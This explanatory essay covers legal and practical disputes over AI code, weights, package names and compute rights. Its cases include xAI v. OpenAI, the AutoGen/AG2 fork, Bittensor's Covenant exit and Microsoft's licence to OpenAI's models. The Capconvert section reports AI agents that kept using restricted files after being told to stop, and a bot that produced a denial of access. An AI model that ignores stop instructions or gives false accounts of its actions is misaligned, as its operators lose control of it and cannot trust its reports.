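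An employer can also be liable for what its employees do as part of their jobs. That didn't help xAI, because Fraiture allegedly did the copying while he still worked for xAI, and Li never worked for OpenAI. Tishler points out that the restraining order keeping Li out of OpenAI protected xAI's files, but also made it much harder for xAI to argue that OpenAI used them through him.

Courts in some American states accept a theory called inevitable disclosure, which holds that a former employee in a similar new job will inevitably use what he learned in the old one. California rejects the theory because it would work like a ban on joining a competitor, which employers there can't impose by contract. Lin also worried about the effect on hiring. If a new employee's possession of a former employer's files were enough for a claim against the new employer, any company could be sued because someone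 it hired had improperly kept files from an old job.

xAI asked for six months to look for more evidence. Lin refused on 9 March, saying that it should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). Its next complaint pointed to OpenAI's questions about Li's past projects and about where he would fit best. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Lin is reported to have called these parts of the hiring process "routine". She dismissed the case again on 15 June 2026, this time without permission to amend.

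A court can sometimes restrain the new employer too. In April 2026 a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction in a dispute between two companies that supply data services to AI developers. *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that the order covered information the defendants had allegedly obtained while interviewing and hiring a rival's employee. The plaintiff alleged that the information had reached the new employer, a link xAI couldn't supply.

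When a founder leaves to start his own company, it is also much harder to separate his conduct from the new company's, because what he does as its head will usually count as the company's conduct. Hayden AI, a San Francisco start-up that makes software for cities, has sued its co-founder and former chief executive, Chris Carson, who now runs a rival called EchoTwin AI. It alleges that he took a large amount of proprietary information, including 41 gigabytes of email, in the days before his removal in September 2024. Ars Technica's *AI startup sues ex-CEO, saying he took 41GB of email* (2026) reports that the company also accuses him of forging board signatures and selling stock without authority. Carson did not respond to the outlet's request for comment. Hayden AI filed these allegations in February 2026, about 17 months after his removal.

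### Proving use inside a trained model

Even a founder's own company may have built its product independently, so the plaintiff often has to prove that the company used the stolen material. In older software cases, the product could provide evidence of this. Tishler cites a suit in which the design software company Autodesk alleged that a rival's program had the same odd bugs as Autodesk's.

Evidence of stolen code is much harder to find in a trained model. Stolen training code might have made a rival's training run cheaper or more stable, but the finished weights contain none of that code. Developers often can't explain which part of the training produced a given ability. Tishler quotes the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic admitting that they don't fully understand how their models work. The evidence that could settle the matter, such as engineering records and the history of the code, is inside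 the defendant's systems. A plaintiff generally gets to see it only after its complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, and xAI never reached that stage.

Copied weights are easier to identify than copied methods. In the Douyin case, the court compared the two models and found their architecture and the data in their layers highly similar. Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences. A founder who retrained a model from scratch using his old company's methods would not produce such a match.

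*WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang* (2019), another case from the Northern District of California, shows how a court can infer that a product uses copied code without examining the product's code. WeRide, which develops self-driving cars, accused its former chief executive and former head of hardware of copying its source code for a new company called AllRide. WeRide could not compare the two companies' code at that stage. But AllRide had publicly demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after one of them left WeRide, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed those abilities independently so quickly.

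The court accepted this as support for a preliminary injunction. It also relied on the position of AllRide's radar, which was at the front centre of the roof, like WeRide's. Most competitors mounted theirs on the bumper or the rear-view mirror. According to the expert, WeRide's code would only have been useful with the radar where WeRide put it.

The strength of this inference depends on how fast an honest team could work. Suppose that before the demonstration there is a 50% chance that a rival used stolen code. If half of all teams with the code could give such a demonstration within ten weeks, but only one in a hundred honest teams could, the odds afterwards are fifty to one that the rival used it. If one in four honest teams could, the odds are only two to one. Tishler makes the same point about AI generally: companies release new abilities all the time, so a sudden improvement is weak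 evidence of theft. AI tools that write code also shorten the time an honest team needs. The argument is therefore strongest against a tiny company that produces something large very soon after its founder left, and much weaker against a laboratory with thousands of engineers.

### Agents that kept running

A court order can cover tools built with the disputed information as well as the information itself. Capconvert, a search marketing agency, accused its former employee Benjamin Brown of secretly developing a competitor, Signyl, while he still worked there, and of using Capconvert's confidential information to develop Signyl's machine learning models. The temporary restraining order in *Capconvert, LLC v. Brown* barred Brown and Signyl from using Capconvert's information, or any bot or AI agent developed, trained or prompted with that information or with reference to it. An agent here is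 a program in which a model carries out tasks by itself, such as reading files and running scheduled jobs.

Capconvert then complained that the agents were still working. Brown admitted that they had continued to use Capconvert's information after the order, but said he had told the agent to stop and to disable all its scheduled jobs. He argued that the remaining activity was a background process and not his own use of the material.

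A federal magistrate judge rejected this on 28 July 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions*, 2026). The order made Brown responsible for not using such agents, so the judge treated their activity as his own violation. Brown had also described himself as a lay person, but the judge found no sign that he had asked a technical expert whether his way of complying would work. Before any punishment, he and Signyl must explain why the court should not hold them in contempt, including for resisting a forensic examination of one of his devices.

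The ruling seems right to put the risk on Brown, who had set the agents up and was in a far better position than Capconvert to stop them. Sending an agent a message is also a poor way to stop it. Removing its access to the files and ending its processes would have worked whether or not it followed instructions.

Agents may also make it harder to establish what happened. *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets* (Tushnet, 2026) describes a document from the earlier injunction ruling in the same case, apparently a prompt that accuses an agent of breaking its most important rule on 26 February 2026. Brown said he meant the document to keep his agents away from Capconvert's files. Another bot reportedly generated text denying that any such access had occurred. Neither text is reliable evidence, since a model can produce a confident account of something it never did. Access logs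 from the system that stored the files would be far better evidence.

### What an order cannot recover

A restraining order works best on files, devices and accounts that someone can find. An examiner who copies a laptop can look for traces of uploads, then delete the files from the accounts that received them. xAI says that by analysing the devices Li gave it, it found several accounts he had never mentioned. But his order covered only devices and accounts he had created or used since joining xAI, and an examiner can't check a drive without knowing it exists.

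If a copy stays hidden, the company depends on the threat of punishment. A person who hides files from a court risks contempt and, in a serious case, prosecution. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison under federal law. This threat may stop an engineer with a career to protect from using or selling what he kept. It won't deter people outside the court's reach or undo the release of a file he has already posted online.

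It is even harder for a court to control what a departing creator knows. Li's work ban kept his knowledge of Grok from competitors for a time, but under Lin's order the ban would no longer stop him from working on a rival model once xAI confirmed that the files had been deleted. He would still have a duty not to disclose xAI's secrets. But an engineer who remembers that one approach failed can save his new employer months of work by steering it elsewhere, and a court would have great difficulty telling this apart from ordinary experience. Deleting every file from Ines's workstation would still leave Halyard with a competitor who knew how to train its model.

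Judges also consider how much an injunction would harm the defendant. When the court granted Capconvert its preliminary injunction in May 2026, Signyl had been running for a couple of months and had no clients, and the judge doubted there was much to shut down. A start-up using stolen technology is therefore easiest to stop early. If it has thousands of customers by the time its founders' former partners can prove their case, a judge may be more inclined to award the partners money and let the model keep running.

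## Who keeps an open project when its makers split?

Trade secret law can't help founders who published their work from the start. If Halyard had released its code and weights under an open licence, Ruth and Ines could not have objected when Omar left with a copy, because anyone would have been entitled to one. They could still have fought over the project's name, its web address and the page that users already visited, since only one side could keep them.

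### What an open licence leaves to fight over

An open licence gives everyone permission in advance. Microsoft, for example, publishes AutoGen, its software for building AI agents, under the MIT License. Anyone may use, change, publish and sell the software without paying a fee, as long as they keep the licence notice. A contributor who falls out with the others can therefore start a fork, a copy of the code developed as a separate project, without anyone's consent. Licences for model weights can be almost as permissive, though some restrict harmful uses.

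These licences cover the files. They don't cover the accounts and names through which people find and install them, and most of those have one holder at a time:

- The repository is the official store of the code and its history, usually on GitHub. Its administrators decide which changes go in and who may propose them.
- A package name is what programmers type to install the software. The command "pip install autogen" normally fetches the newest version that the name's owner has uploaded to the PyPI registry.
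- The domain leads to whatever site its registrant chooses.
- A trademark protects the project's name and logo. Some open licences, such as the Apache License 2.0, explicitly withhold permission to use it.
- The chat server is where users ask for help, and its administrators can silence or exclude anyone.

Users can follow either side, but most follow the name they know. Package names matter especially because many installations are automatic. Suppose a hospital's scheduling program lists pyautogen among the packages it needs, without specifying a version. Whenever the hospital rebuilds its server, the server downloads the newest pyautogen from PyPI. If the name changes hands, the hospital gets different software without anyone there deciding to switch. Its programmers can avoid this by pinning the package, which means specifying the version they want.

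### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Several groups made Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into pictures. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credited Patrick Esser of Runway, a New York start-up, and Robin Rombach of a research group at LMU Munich with leading the work. They built on their own earlier research, with help from Stability's team and two open research communities. Stability paid for the computing that trained the model.

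Runway published version 1.5 on the hosting site Hugging Face around 20 October 2022, judging by the edit history of Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page. For weeks, users had been expecting Stability to release the new version.

In *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page, Hugging Face employee julien-c reported that Stability had asked for the model's removal, calling it a leak of Stability's intellectual property. Hugging Face was still waiting for a formal legal request and didn't know what agreements existed between the two companies. In the meantime, it let anyone keep downloading the model, but it put a warning on the page, reserved the right to disable it, and asked both sides to explain themselves in public.

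Runway's chief executive replied in the thread that there had been no breach. He described version 1.5 as a continuation of work by Esser and Rombach, noted that the model had an open licence, and thanked Stability for its "compute donation". Stability's lawyers then withdrew the request and Hugging Face closed the thread, apparently within about a day. Stability did not explain in the thread why it had changed its mind.

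The licence on the earlier versions was irrevocable and let anyone distribute derivatives, but it didn't oblige developers to publish the derivatives they made. One commenter therefore went too far in arguing that nobody could steal version 1.5 because it was a derivative. An outsider who took an unfinished version from Stability's servers might well have broken trade secret or computer-fraud law. Runway was in a much better position, since its own employee had co-led the research. It may have promised Stability not to publish first, but neither company showed Hugging Face the agreements that would settle this. Stability's claim was also uncertain because copyright may not cover model weights.

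Another commenter defended taking a disputed model down first and examining the claim later, because a wrongful release usually does more harm than a short delay. That argument is a good one when applied to model weights, which nobody can recall after release. But such takedowns also let any company with a plausible complaint temporarily block a rival's release. Hugging Face left the model up, which in effect decided the dispute in Runway's favor, since a later removal could not have reached the copies people had already made.

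Runway itself tried to remove the model two years later. By then, Stanford researchers had found that the dataset used to train it contained links to images of child sexual abuse, and people were using the model to generate more such images. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Runway took the model off Hugging Face on Thursday, 29 August 2024. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. A researcher at the University of California, Berkeley had asked the company a few days earlier why the model was still available.

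Version 1.5 was then the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with more than six million downloads in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Hugging Face told the magazine's contributors that it had not removed the model. Stability, which had once called the file a leak of its own property, now stressed that it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5. Civitai, another hosting site, still offered the model and hundreds of others derived from it, and said it would remove version 1.5 only if there was evidence of misuse.

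The model was also back on Hugging Face within days. A community account called *SD v1.5* had a copy there by 7 September 2024, and its page later showed 2.36 million downloads. The *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* for another user's copy describes it as a mirror of the old Runway page with no connection to the company. Runway had deleted only one of a very large number of copies, and the licence let the other holders upload theirs, so a new owner of the Runway page could not have withdrawn the model either.

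After the removal, programs that requested the model under Runway's name got an error. In aki0327's *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user who couldn't download the model asked Hugging Face to reset his permission, and a reply sent him to the community copy. Someone who asks can find that copy in a minute. The removal may have kept the model from some casual users, but it could not stop anyone determined to misuse it.

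### AutoGen and AG2

Runway's file mattered more than the web address where it was hosted. The address matters more for software that changes every few weeks, because users depend on it for each new version.

AutoGen grew out of a collaboration between Chi Wang of Microsoft Research and Qingyun Wu of Penn State University, who had worked on an earlier open project together since 2019. Wang later moved to Google DeepMind. In an interview with Forward Future, an AI news site, Wu said they left Microsoft's umbrella because big companies have their own priorities, which can slow a project down or steer it away from what its community needs.

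In *Microsoft Autogen Has Split in 2... Wait 3... No, 4 Parts*, Maxim Saplin, a programmer who had contributed to AutoGen, writes that some of the project's original creators started a fork in September 2024. In November they moved it to a separate location on GitHub and renamed it AG2. They also kept the package names autogen and pyautogen, and AutoGen's server on the chat service Discord.

Microsoft still had the original repository, its history and its place at the top of search results. But in *Clearing Up AutoGen Fork Confusion*, published on 14 November 2024, Microsoft admitted that it had no administrative access to pyautogen and that the current version had nothing to do with its project. Many of its people could no longer read or post on the Discord server either. The AutoGen FAQ attributes the loss of access to a change of package ownership "done without our involvement", and doesn't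 name who made it. The change need not have involved hacking, because PyPI lets one owner of a package remove another, much as Omar's root login let him delete Ruth's.

Microsoft worked around the loss by opening a new Discord server and publishing its software under new names, mainly autogen-agentchat. But for the next eight months, anyone who followed an old tutorial and typed "pip install pyautogen" got AG2's software. AG2 described pyautogen and autogen as aliases for its own package.

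Microsoft then got the name back. It wrote in *Setup publishing for pyautogen package*, a change to the AutoGen code, that it had "regained admin access", but did not explain how. It could have used PyPI's policy for name disputes or settled the matter privately with the other side. pepy.tech's *pyautogen* page, which tracks downloads, dates Microsoft's first new release to 15 July 2025.

That release, version 0.10.0, does little more than install autogen-agentchat. Microsoft had rewritten AutoGen from scratch by then, and programs written for the old version need changes to work with the new one. PyPI treats 0.10 as newer than AG2's 0.9, so a server set to install the newest pyautogen would have switched from AG2's framework to Microsoft's rewrite without warning. AG2's takeover in 2024 was less disruptive for users because its early releases were close to the AutoGen they already had.

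Even so, recovering the name did not bring back most of the downloads. Over a recent quarter, versions 0.3.0, 0.5.3 and 0.9, all from AG2's time in charge, made up 54 per cent of pyautogen downloads, while 0.10.0 made up 13 per cent. These figures include downloads by automated test systems, so they don't measure the number of users. But they suggest that many programs pin an older version, which they keep installing regardless of who owns the name.

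By default, the four names now lead to three different frameworks:

| Package name | What it installs | Who controls the name |
|---|---|---|
| pyautogen | Version 0.10.0, which installs Microsoft's rewritten AutoGen | Microsoft |
| autogen-agentchat | Microsoft's rewritten AutoGen, or the old 0.2 version on request | Microsoft |
| autogen | Version 0.14.1 of AG2 Classic, which descends from the original code | AG2 |
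| ag2 | Version 1.3.4 of a framework that AG2 has redesigned | AG2 |

PyPI's *AutoGen Developers* page confirms the first row, since it lists pyautogen under the same account as Microsoft's other agent packages. The last row results from a change AG2 made to its own package. According to AG2's *Release History*, the name ag2 installed the classic framework until version 1.0. AG2's instructions for installing the old framework now conflict, because the AG2 package page tells users to install "ag2-classic", while the AG2 Classic documentation says that only "autogen" works.

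Both sides have since stopped adding features to the software they split over. AG2 Classic gets only security and other critical fixes. Microsoft says in the introduction to its *AutoGen* repository that the project is in maintenance mode, and directs new users to its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework. The old names are still valuable because so many existing programs refer to them.

### Who counts as an original creator

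AG2 presents itself as the continuation of AutoGen, "led by the original AutoGen creators and contributors". In comments under Saplin's article, two Microsoft employees objected to similar wording. Gagan Bansal, second author of the AutoGen research paper, wrote that only a subset of the initial creators had left, and that just one full-time Microsoft employee had quit the team since 2023. Marc Sweet, an architect of the rewrite, accused that former employee of implying that AG2 was the official project. Microsoft thanked Wu and Wang in its *Clarification Regarding AutoGen Forks* but pointed to hundreds of contributors, including more than 20 people at Microsoft in the past year.

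Both descriptions can be true, since Wu and Wang were there at the beginning and led the project, and most of the people who built it with them stayed. Saplin added that, in his experience, independent volunteers like him had made a significant share of the changes, perhaps most. Bansal proposed a phrase from a newsletter by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, "part of the Autogen team split off", which is probably the fairest short account.

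The answer matters for persuading users, because someone choosing between two nearly identical packages will tend to trust the one whose makers seem to understand it best. It does not affect who may use the code, since the MIT License gives Wu, Microsoft and every volunteer the same permission.

### OpenCode and Crush

Wu and Wang left with package names but without the repository. When the makers of OpenCode, a tool for writing code with AI models in a text terminal, split in 2025, one had the repository and the other two had the domain.

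The most complete short account is second-hand. A user called moozilla on the forum Hacker News posted a summary that Google's Gemini model had made from two posts on X and a video. According to this summary, Kujtim Hoxha started the project as TermAI, using open-source libraries from a company called Charm. Two developers known as Dax and Adam joined him. They renamed the project OpenCode. Dax bought the domain opencode.ai, and he and Adam improved the design and promoted the tool to their followers.

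Charm then offered Hoxha a full-time job working on the project. He accepted and, as the repository's owner, moved it to Charm's account. Its GitHub stars, bookmarks that programmers treat as a sign of popularity, went with it. Dax and Adam objected that a community project should not belong to a company backed by venture capital. The summary also mentions allegations that Charm rewrote the project's history to remove Dax's contributions, banned Adam from the repository and deleted critical comments. Charm would have had access to do all this, but the summary contains no evidence that it did.

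Charm's side based its claim on who had come first. In a change to the project's front page titled *Merge remote-tracking branch 'origin/public_main'*, Hoxha described the project as the original OpenCode repository, continuing at Charm "with its original creator". Dax and Adam claimed the brand because they had named the tool and made it known. They launched their own version, also called OpenCode, so for a while users had to choose between two tools with the same name.

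Charm gave up the name and called its version Crush. According to the summary, it did so because of a public backlash, but in the notice Hoxha said only that development would continue under a new name before a relaunch. Nobody seems to have asked a court who owned the name. A trademark case might have been long and uncertain, because Dax and Adam could have argued that they had built the name's reputation, and Charm that it belonged to the project Hoxha had started.

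According to a reply below the summary, Dax and Adam wrote their new version from scratch instead of forking the old code. If so, they gave up all the software but kept a name, a domain and an audience, and still ended up with the project called OpenCode. A few skilled people can replace a coding tool like this in weeks because it depends on models that other companies run. Replacing a model that cost millions to train would have been far harder.

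### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Bittensor, the blockchain network behind the software package in *Justm2j LLC v. Brewer*, is supposed to make struggles over control pointless because nobody controls it. It keeps its accounts on a public ledger copied across many computers. The network consists of subnets, each of which is a competition to do one kind of work, such as training a model. Each subnet has an owner who sets its rules, participants who do the work, and others who score the results.

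The network pays for this with newly created tokens, called emissions. Each subnet also has its own alpha token. Trading in that token affects the subnet's share of emissions, so an investor who sells a lot of it reduces the income of the people working there.

Covenant AI ran three subnets on Bittensor: Templar for training models, Basilica for supplying computing power, and Grail for refining trained models. On 9 April 2026 its founder, Sam Dare, announced that Covenant was leaving the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported his central charge, that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves still ran it. Upgrades to Bittensor's rules go through a "triumvirate" of three people who share a multisig, a digital lock that needs more than one person's key to open. Dare alleged that Steeves controlled the group in practice and made changes whenever he liked. He also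 accused Steeves of four hostile acts against Covenant.

Steeves answered those four accusations the next day, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reported. Public records could settle some of the dispute:

| Dare's allegation | Steeves's answer | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| He suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets | He has no power to. He sold alpha tokens, which lowers emissions whoever sells | The ledger for payments and sales; the network's code for whether anyone has such a power |
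| He took away Covenant's moderation rights | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting criticism on Discord, then restored the right | Discord's own logs |
| He declared Covenant's infrastructure obsolete | He was unsure what this meant, and Dare had closed his own channels | Old posts, once Dare says what he meant |
| He sold tokens to put pressure on Covenant | The sales were less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams | The ledger for size and timing, but not for motive |
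| He controls the three-person group | No direct answer | The ledger for which keys approved an upgrade, but not for who made the decision |

The two men may partly be describing the same events. Steeves admitted selling alpha tokens, which reduces a subnet's emissions. He said he sold because the subnets weren't running and were destroying nearly all the rewards meant for the people working on them. The ledger should show whether his description of the subnets is right.

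Steeves also said he had no privileges beyond those of an ordinary token holder. That could be true of emissions without answering Dare's main charge. Whoever controls upgrades can change how the network calculates emissions or who owns a subnet, so the three keys matter more than anything an ordinary holder can do. The ledger can show that two keys approved a change, but not whether the second person felt free to refuse.

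The clearest evidence on the ledger concerned Dare himself. *The Bittensor Schism*, published by TAO Daily, a news site that covers the network, found two transfers of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, Bittensor's main token, within hours of his announcement. These were the proceeds from selling his subnets' tokens, worth about $10 million. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours, and many people in the community called the exit a fraud on investors. The sale gives Dare a financial motive, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about the triumvirate, because a founder who believed his own accusations would also have had good reason to sell.

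The owner of another subnet, who goes by Fish, claimed that Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail and had given Dare the owner key to Templar for free. So the original creator of these subnets was also in dispute, but Dare now held the Templar key regardless of what Steeves had contributed.

### The 72-billion-parameter model

Covenant's best-known product was Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. More than 70 independent contributors trained it over ordinary internet connections, according to TAO Daily. This was possible because Covenant's method compressed the data they had to exchange by a factor of about 146. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1, close to the score of Meta's much older Llama 2 70B. It was far behind the best models of 2026, but no group had trained a larger one this way.

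Dare said that Covenant's team, models and research would continue outside Bittensor. The network's rules could not prevent this. The ledger records tokens and keys, while the weights are ordinary files on machines the triumvirate does not control. Covenant probably could not withdraw the model from everyone else either. In this kind of training, each contributor usually works on a full copy of the model and sends the others only the changes, so dozens of people may have kept a nearly finished version.

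Neither side could easily repeat the training alone. Covenant took the team that had managed the subnets and knew how to run the training, but Bittensor kept the subnets, whose emissions had paid the contributors. Steeves suggested that the subnets could run "headless" and proposed lock-based ownership, a new system in which a team would hold a subnet for as long as it kept its own tokens locked up. If an owner began unlocking tokens, investors would see it before he could sell them and could move their support to another team.

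This would have given holders of Covenant's tokens some warning in April 2026. But it would do nothing about the triumvirate, which would presumably have to approve the new system.

### Who acted as umpire

| Project | What either side could copy | What only one side could hold | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | The weights | Runway's page on Hugging Face | Stability withdrew its request to the host |
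| AutoGen | The code | The repository, each package name, the old Discord server | Microsoft regained one name; AG2 kept the other |
| OpenCode | The code | The repository and its stars, the domain | Charm chose a new name |
| Covenant AI | The training method and probably the weights | The subnets and the upgrade keys | Covenant left |

No judge decided any of these disputes, partly because an order to return the code or weights would have been pointless when the licence let everybody keep them. A trademark claim was possible in at least two of the cases, but it would have taken longer than users took to choose a side.

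The companies that host open projects come closest to being able to settle these disputes, but they are poorly placed to judge them. Hugging Face could have disabled Runway's page in seconds, but it didn't know what the two companies had agreed. PyPI can see which account owns a name, but not who wrote the software or who employed them. A host that does nothing leaves control with whoever has the login, which is sometimes the right result but can also reward whoever acted first. Bittensor has no host to appeal to, and the closest substitute is its triumvirate, which was the subject of Dare's complaint.

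A short written agreement would help more than a better arbiter. When a project starts, its makers can record who owns the name and domain, and what happens to both if someone leaves. They can also put the package and repository under an organisation's account, with administrators from more than one employer. Such an agreement can't stop a departing administrator from removing the others, but it gives a host like PyPI a reason to restore them within days, whereas Microsoft waited eight months.

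## What does the company that supplies the computing control?

Stability AI paid for the computing that trained Stable Diffusion, but that did not stop Runway from publishing version 1.5. Microsoft, which has paid for far more computing for OpenAI, is in a stronger position because it also negotiated exclusive hosting, a licence to the models, a share of revenue, a veto over major corporate changes and, later, shares. Only the hosting and the licence gave it direct power over the weights. The other rights brought in money or made it harder for OpenAI to act without Microsoft's consent.

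### Computing without a licence

OpenAI's early suppliers had little control over it. According to court exhibits that GeekWire examined, Amazon gave OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million in committed funds, but OpenAI still moved to Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, in November 2016. The next year OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a program for the video game Dota 2. Microsoft thought the deal would cost it too much, so OpenAI went to Google. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI was treating his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips that train AI models). A supplier in that position can interrupt a training run, but its customer can take the model's weights to a competitor.

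Microsoft got much better terms in July 2019, when it invested $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for commercialising "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI still chose what to license then. Its co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology".

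Fortune also reported that Microsoft had a right to a seat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit but had not used it. Microsoft still had no seat in November 2023, when it learned only minutes before chief executive Sam Altman that the board had decided to dismiss him.

According to an OpenAI memo from June 2019, also among the exhibits, changes to the company's structure, payments to its partners and any merger or dissolution needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the money in its new for-profit arm. Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent, so it could veto any of these by itself. But it could not use the veto to make OpenAI release a model or hire a chief executive.

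### Money that OpenAI could spend in one place

Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI in 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023. OpenAI had received a fraction of the $10 billion by 18 November 2023, the day after Altman's dismissal, according to people familiar with the agreements cited in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, 2023). They said that Microsoft was paying in instalments and that a significant portion was cloud computing purchases instead of cash. The report gives no exact figure, and both companies declined to comment. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team* describes most of Microsoft's investment as computing credits.

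Credits tie a company to its investor more tightly than cash does. Suppose Halyard's cloud provider invests $10 million in it, $2 million in cash and $8 million in credits spread evenly over four years. If they fall out after one year, Halyard loses the remaining $6 million in credits and must find cash to pay another provider. The investor also gives up less than $10 million, because a dollar of credit costs it only what it spends on running the servers, plus the revenue from any paying customers it turns away. But credits can make a supplier's sales look worse. The Information found that OpenAI had barely generated revenue as an Azure customer because the 2019 deal included so many credits.

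The unpaid instalments gave Microsoft leverage over OpenAI. OpenAI was reportedly earning about $80 million a month, and Fortune (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the company could keep going without Microsoft's money. But the contract was not public, so it was also unclear whether Microsoft could lawfully withhold any of it. If OpenAI had run out of money, Microsoft would have lost the developer of the models used in its own products.

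### What the licence covers

Microsoft hosted OpenAI's models exclusively, so the weights were on its machines and it could in practice stop the models. A host normally has no right to use a customer's files for its own business, but the licence gave Microsoft that right. Albergotti reported that the licence let Microsoft keep running OpenAI's current models on its servers even if the relationship broke down.

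In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) described its rights as covering OpenAI's models and infrastructure, for use in products such as its Copilot assistant. The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced that October is more precise, because it separates two kinds of intellectual property:

- Research covers the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, and also models meant only for research or internal use. Microsoft's rights to it would end in 2030 at the latest.
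- The weights, the model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning a model do not count as research. Microsoft kept its rights to these, and its rights to models and products now ran through 2032.

Microsoft could therefore run the models, copy them within its own systems, adapt them and sell access to them. None of the published terms lets it post the weights for anyone to download. If the two companies separated, Microsoft would have working models but might lack the methods to train better ones, so its licence would lose value as competitors improved.

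The contract also restricted what each company could do with its own work. Microsoft could not pursue AGI independently until an agreement in October 2025 allowed it to. Even then, if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models had to stay within computing limits. The same agreement allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, which means OpenAI had needed Microsoft's consent to publish weights it owned.

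### A safety board and a test in India

The two companies also had a joint Deployment Safety Board for deciding when a model was ready for users. In its response for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021. The board would review models that exceeded agreed capability thresholds before their first release, and Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models reviewed.

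Microsoft gave users in India a version of GPT-4 through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it, according to testimony in Musk's lawsuit by Campbell, a former OpenAI employee (*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). She said the model itself did not pose a huge risk, but the company needed reliable procedures before its technology became more powerful.

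A New Yorker investigation had also described the test, which took place in 2022. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the investigation found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then later confirmed it.

The safety board had a procedure, but Microsoft apparently needed nothing more from OpenAI to begin the release, because it already had the model, the servers and the search engine. A safety board can prevent such a release only if someone outside the company that wants it controls something the release requires, such as a key that decrypts the model's weights.

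### The AGI clause

The words "pre-AGI" in the 2019 announcement referred to a clause that let OpenAI end Microsoft's access. If OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would have no right to later models. OpenAI alone could make that decision, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it might do so too early (Fortune, 2025). The clause was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the nonprofit's control, whatever Microsoft had paid for earlier ones.

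The charter's definition was too vague for such an expensive decision, because people can disagree about which work is economically valuable and how to measure how well a system does it. The companies reportedly agreed on a financial test in 2023. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report that under that test OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

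A system's potential earnings are an odd measure of its intelligence, but this test protected Microsoft from losing its rights before OpenAI could plausibly pay what it owed. It still left room for dispute, because OpenAI could have made a declaration based on a forecast and Microsoft could have challenged the forecast.

A declaration would also have been hard to enforce in 2023. It would have changed Microsoft's rights but not deleted any files, and OpenAI was training its next models on Microsoft's servers. To keep those models from Microsoft, OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's cooperation, a court order or enough computing elsewhere. Although the clause gave the board legal control over future models, Microsoft had much of the practical control.

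In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that OpenAI's board could no longer vote to end Microsoft's access to new models. An independent panel of experts now had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails". Verification would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods.

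### What Microsoft's consent was worth

OpenAI accepted these terms because it needed Microsoft's approval to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the veto from 2019 covered the change, though he also stressed that Microsoft had "zero voting rights". OpenAI had to complete the change by the end of the year or lose an investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank.

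Microsoft received about 27 per cent of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion, along with the longer licence. OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new computing, so OpenAI no longer had to offer it the work before going to a competitor. That right had replaced Azure's full exclusivity on new capacity in January 2025. Six days after the October deal closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon.

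Microsoft's 27 per cent shareholding gave it a large interest in OpenAI's profits, and the new terms removed the earlier cap on its returns. But the holding was not enough to win a shareholder vote alone. Shares also do not give any shareholder the right to enter a data centre and run the model, so Microsoft still relied on its licence to do that.

### The dispute over Amazon

Microsoft had kept an important exclusive right to host the API that developers needed to build OpenAI's models into their own software. The API had to run on Azure, whether Microsoft or OpenAI sold it. In February 2026 OpenAI and Amazon announced a partnership that seemed to test this rule. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents.

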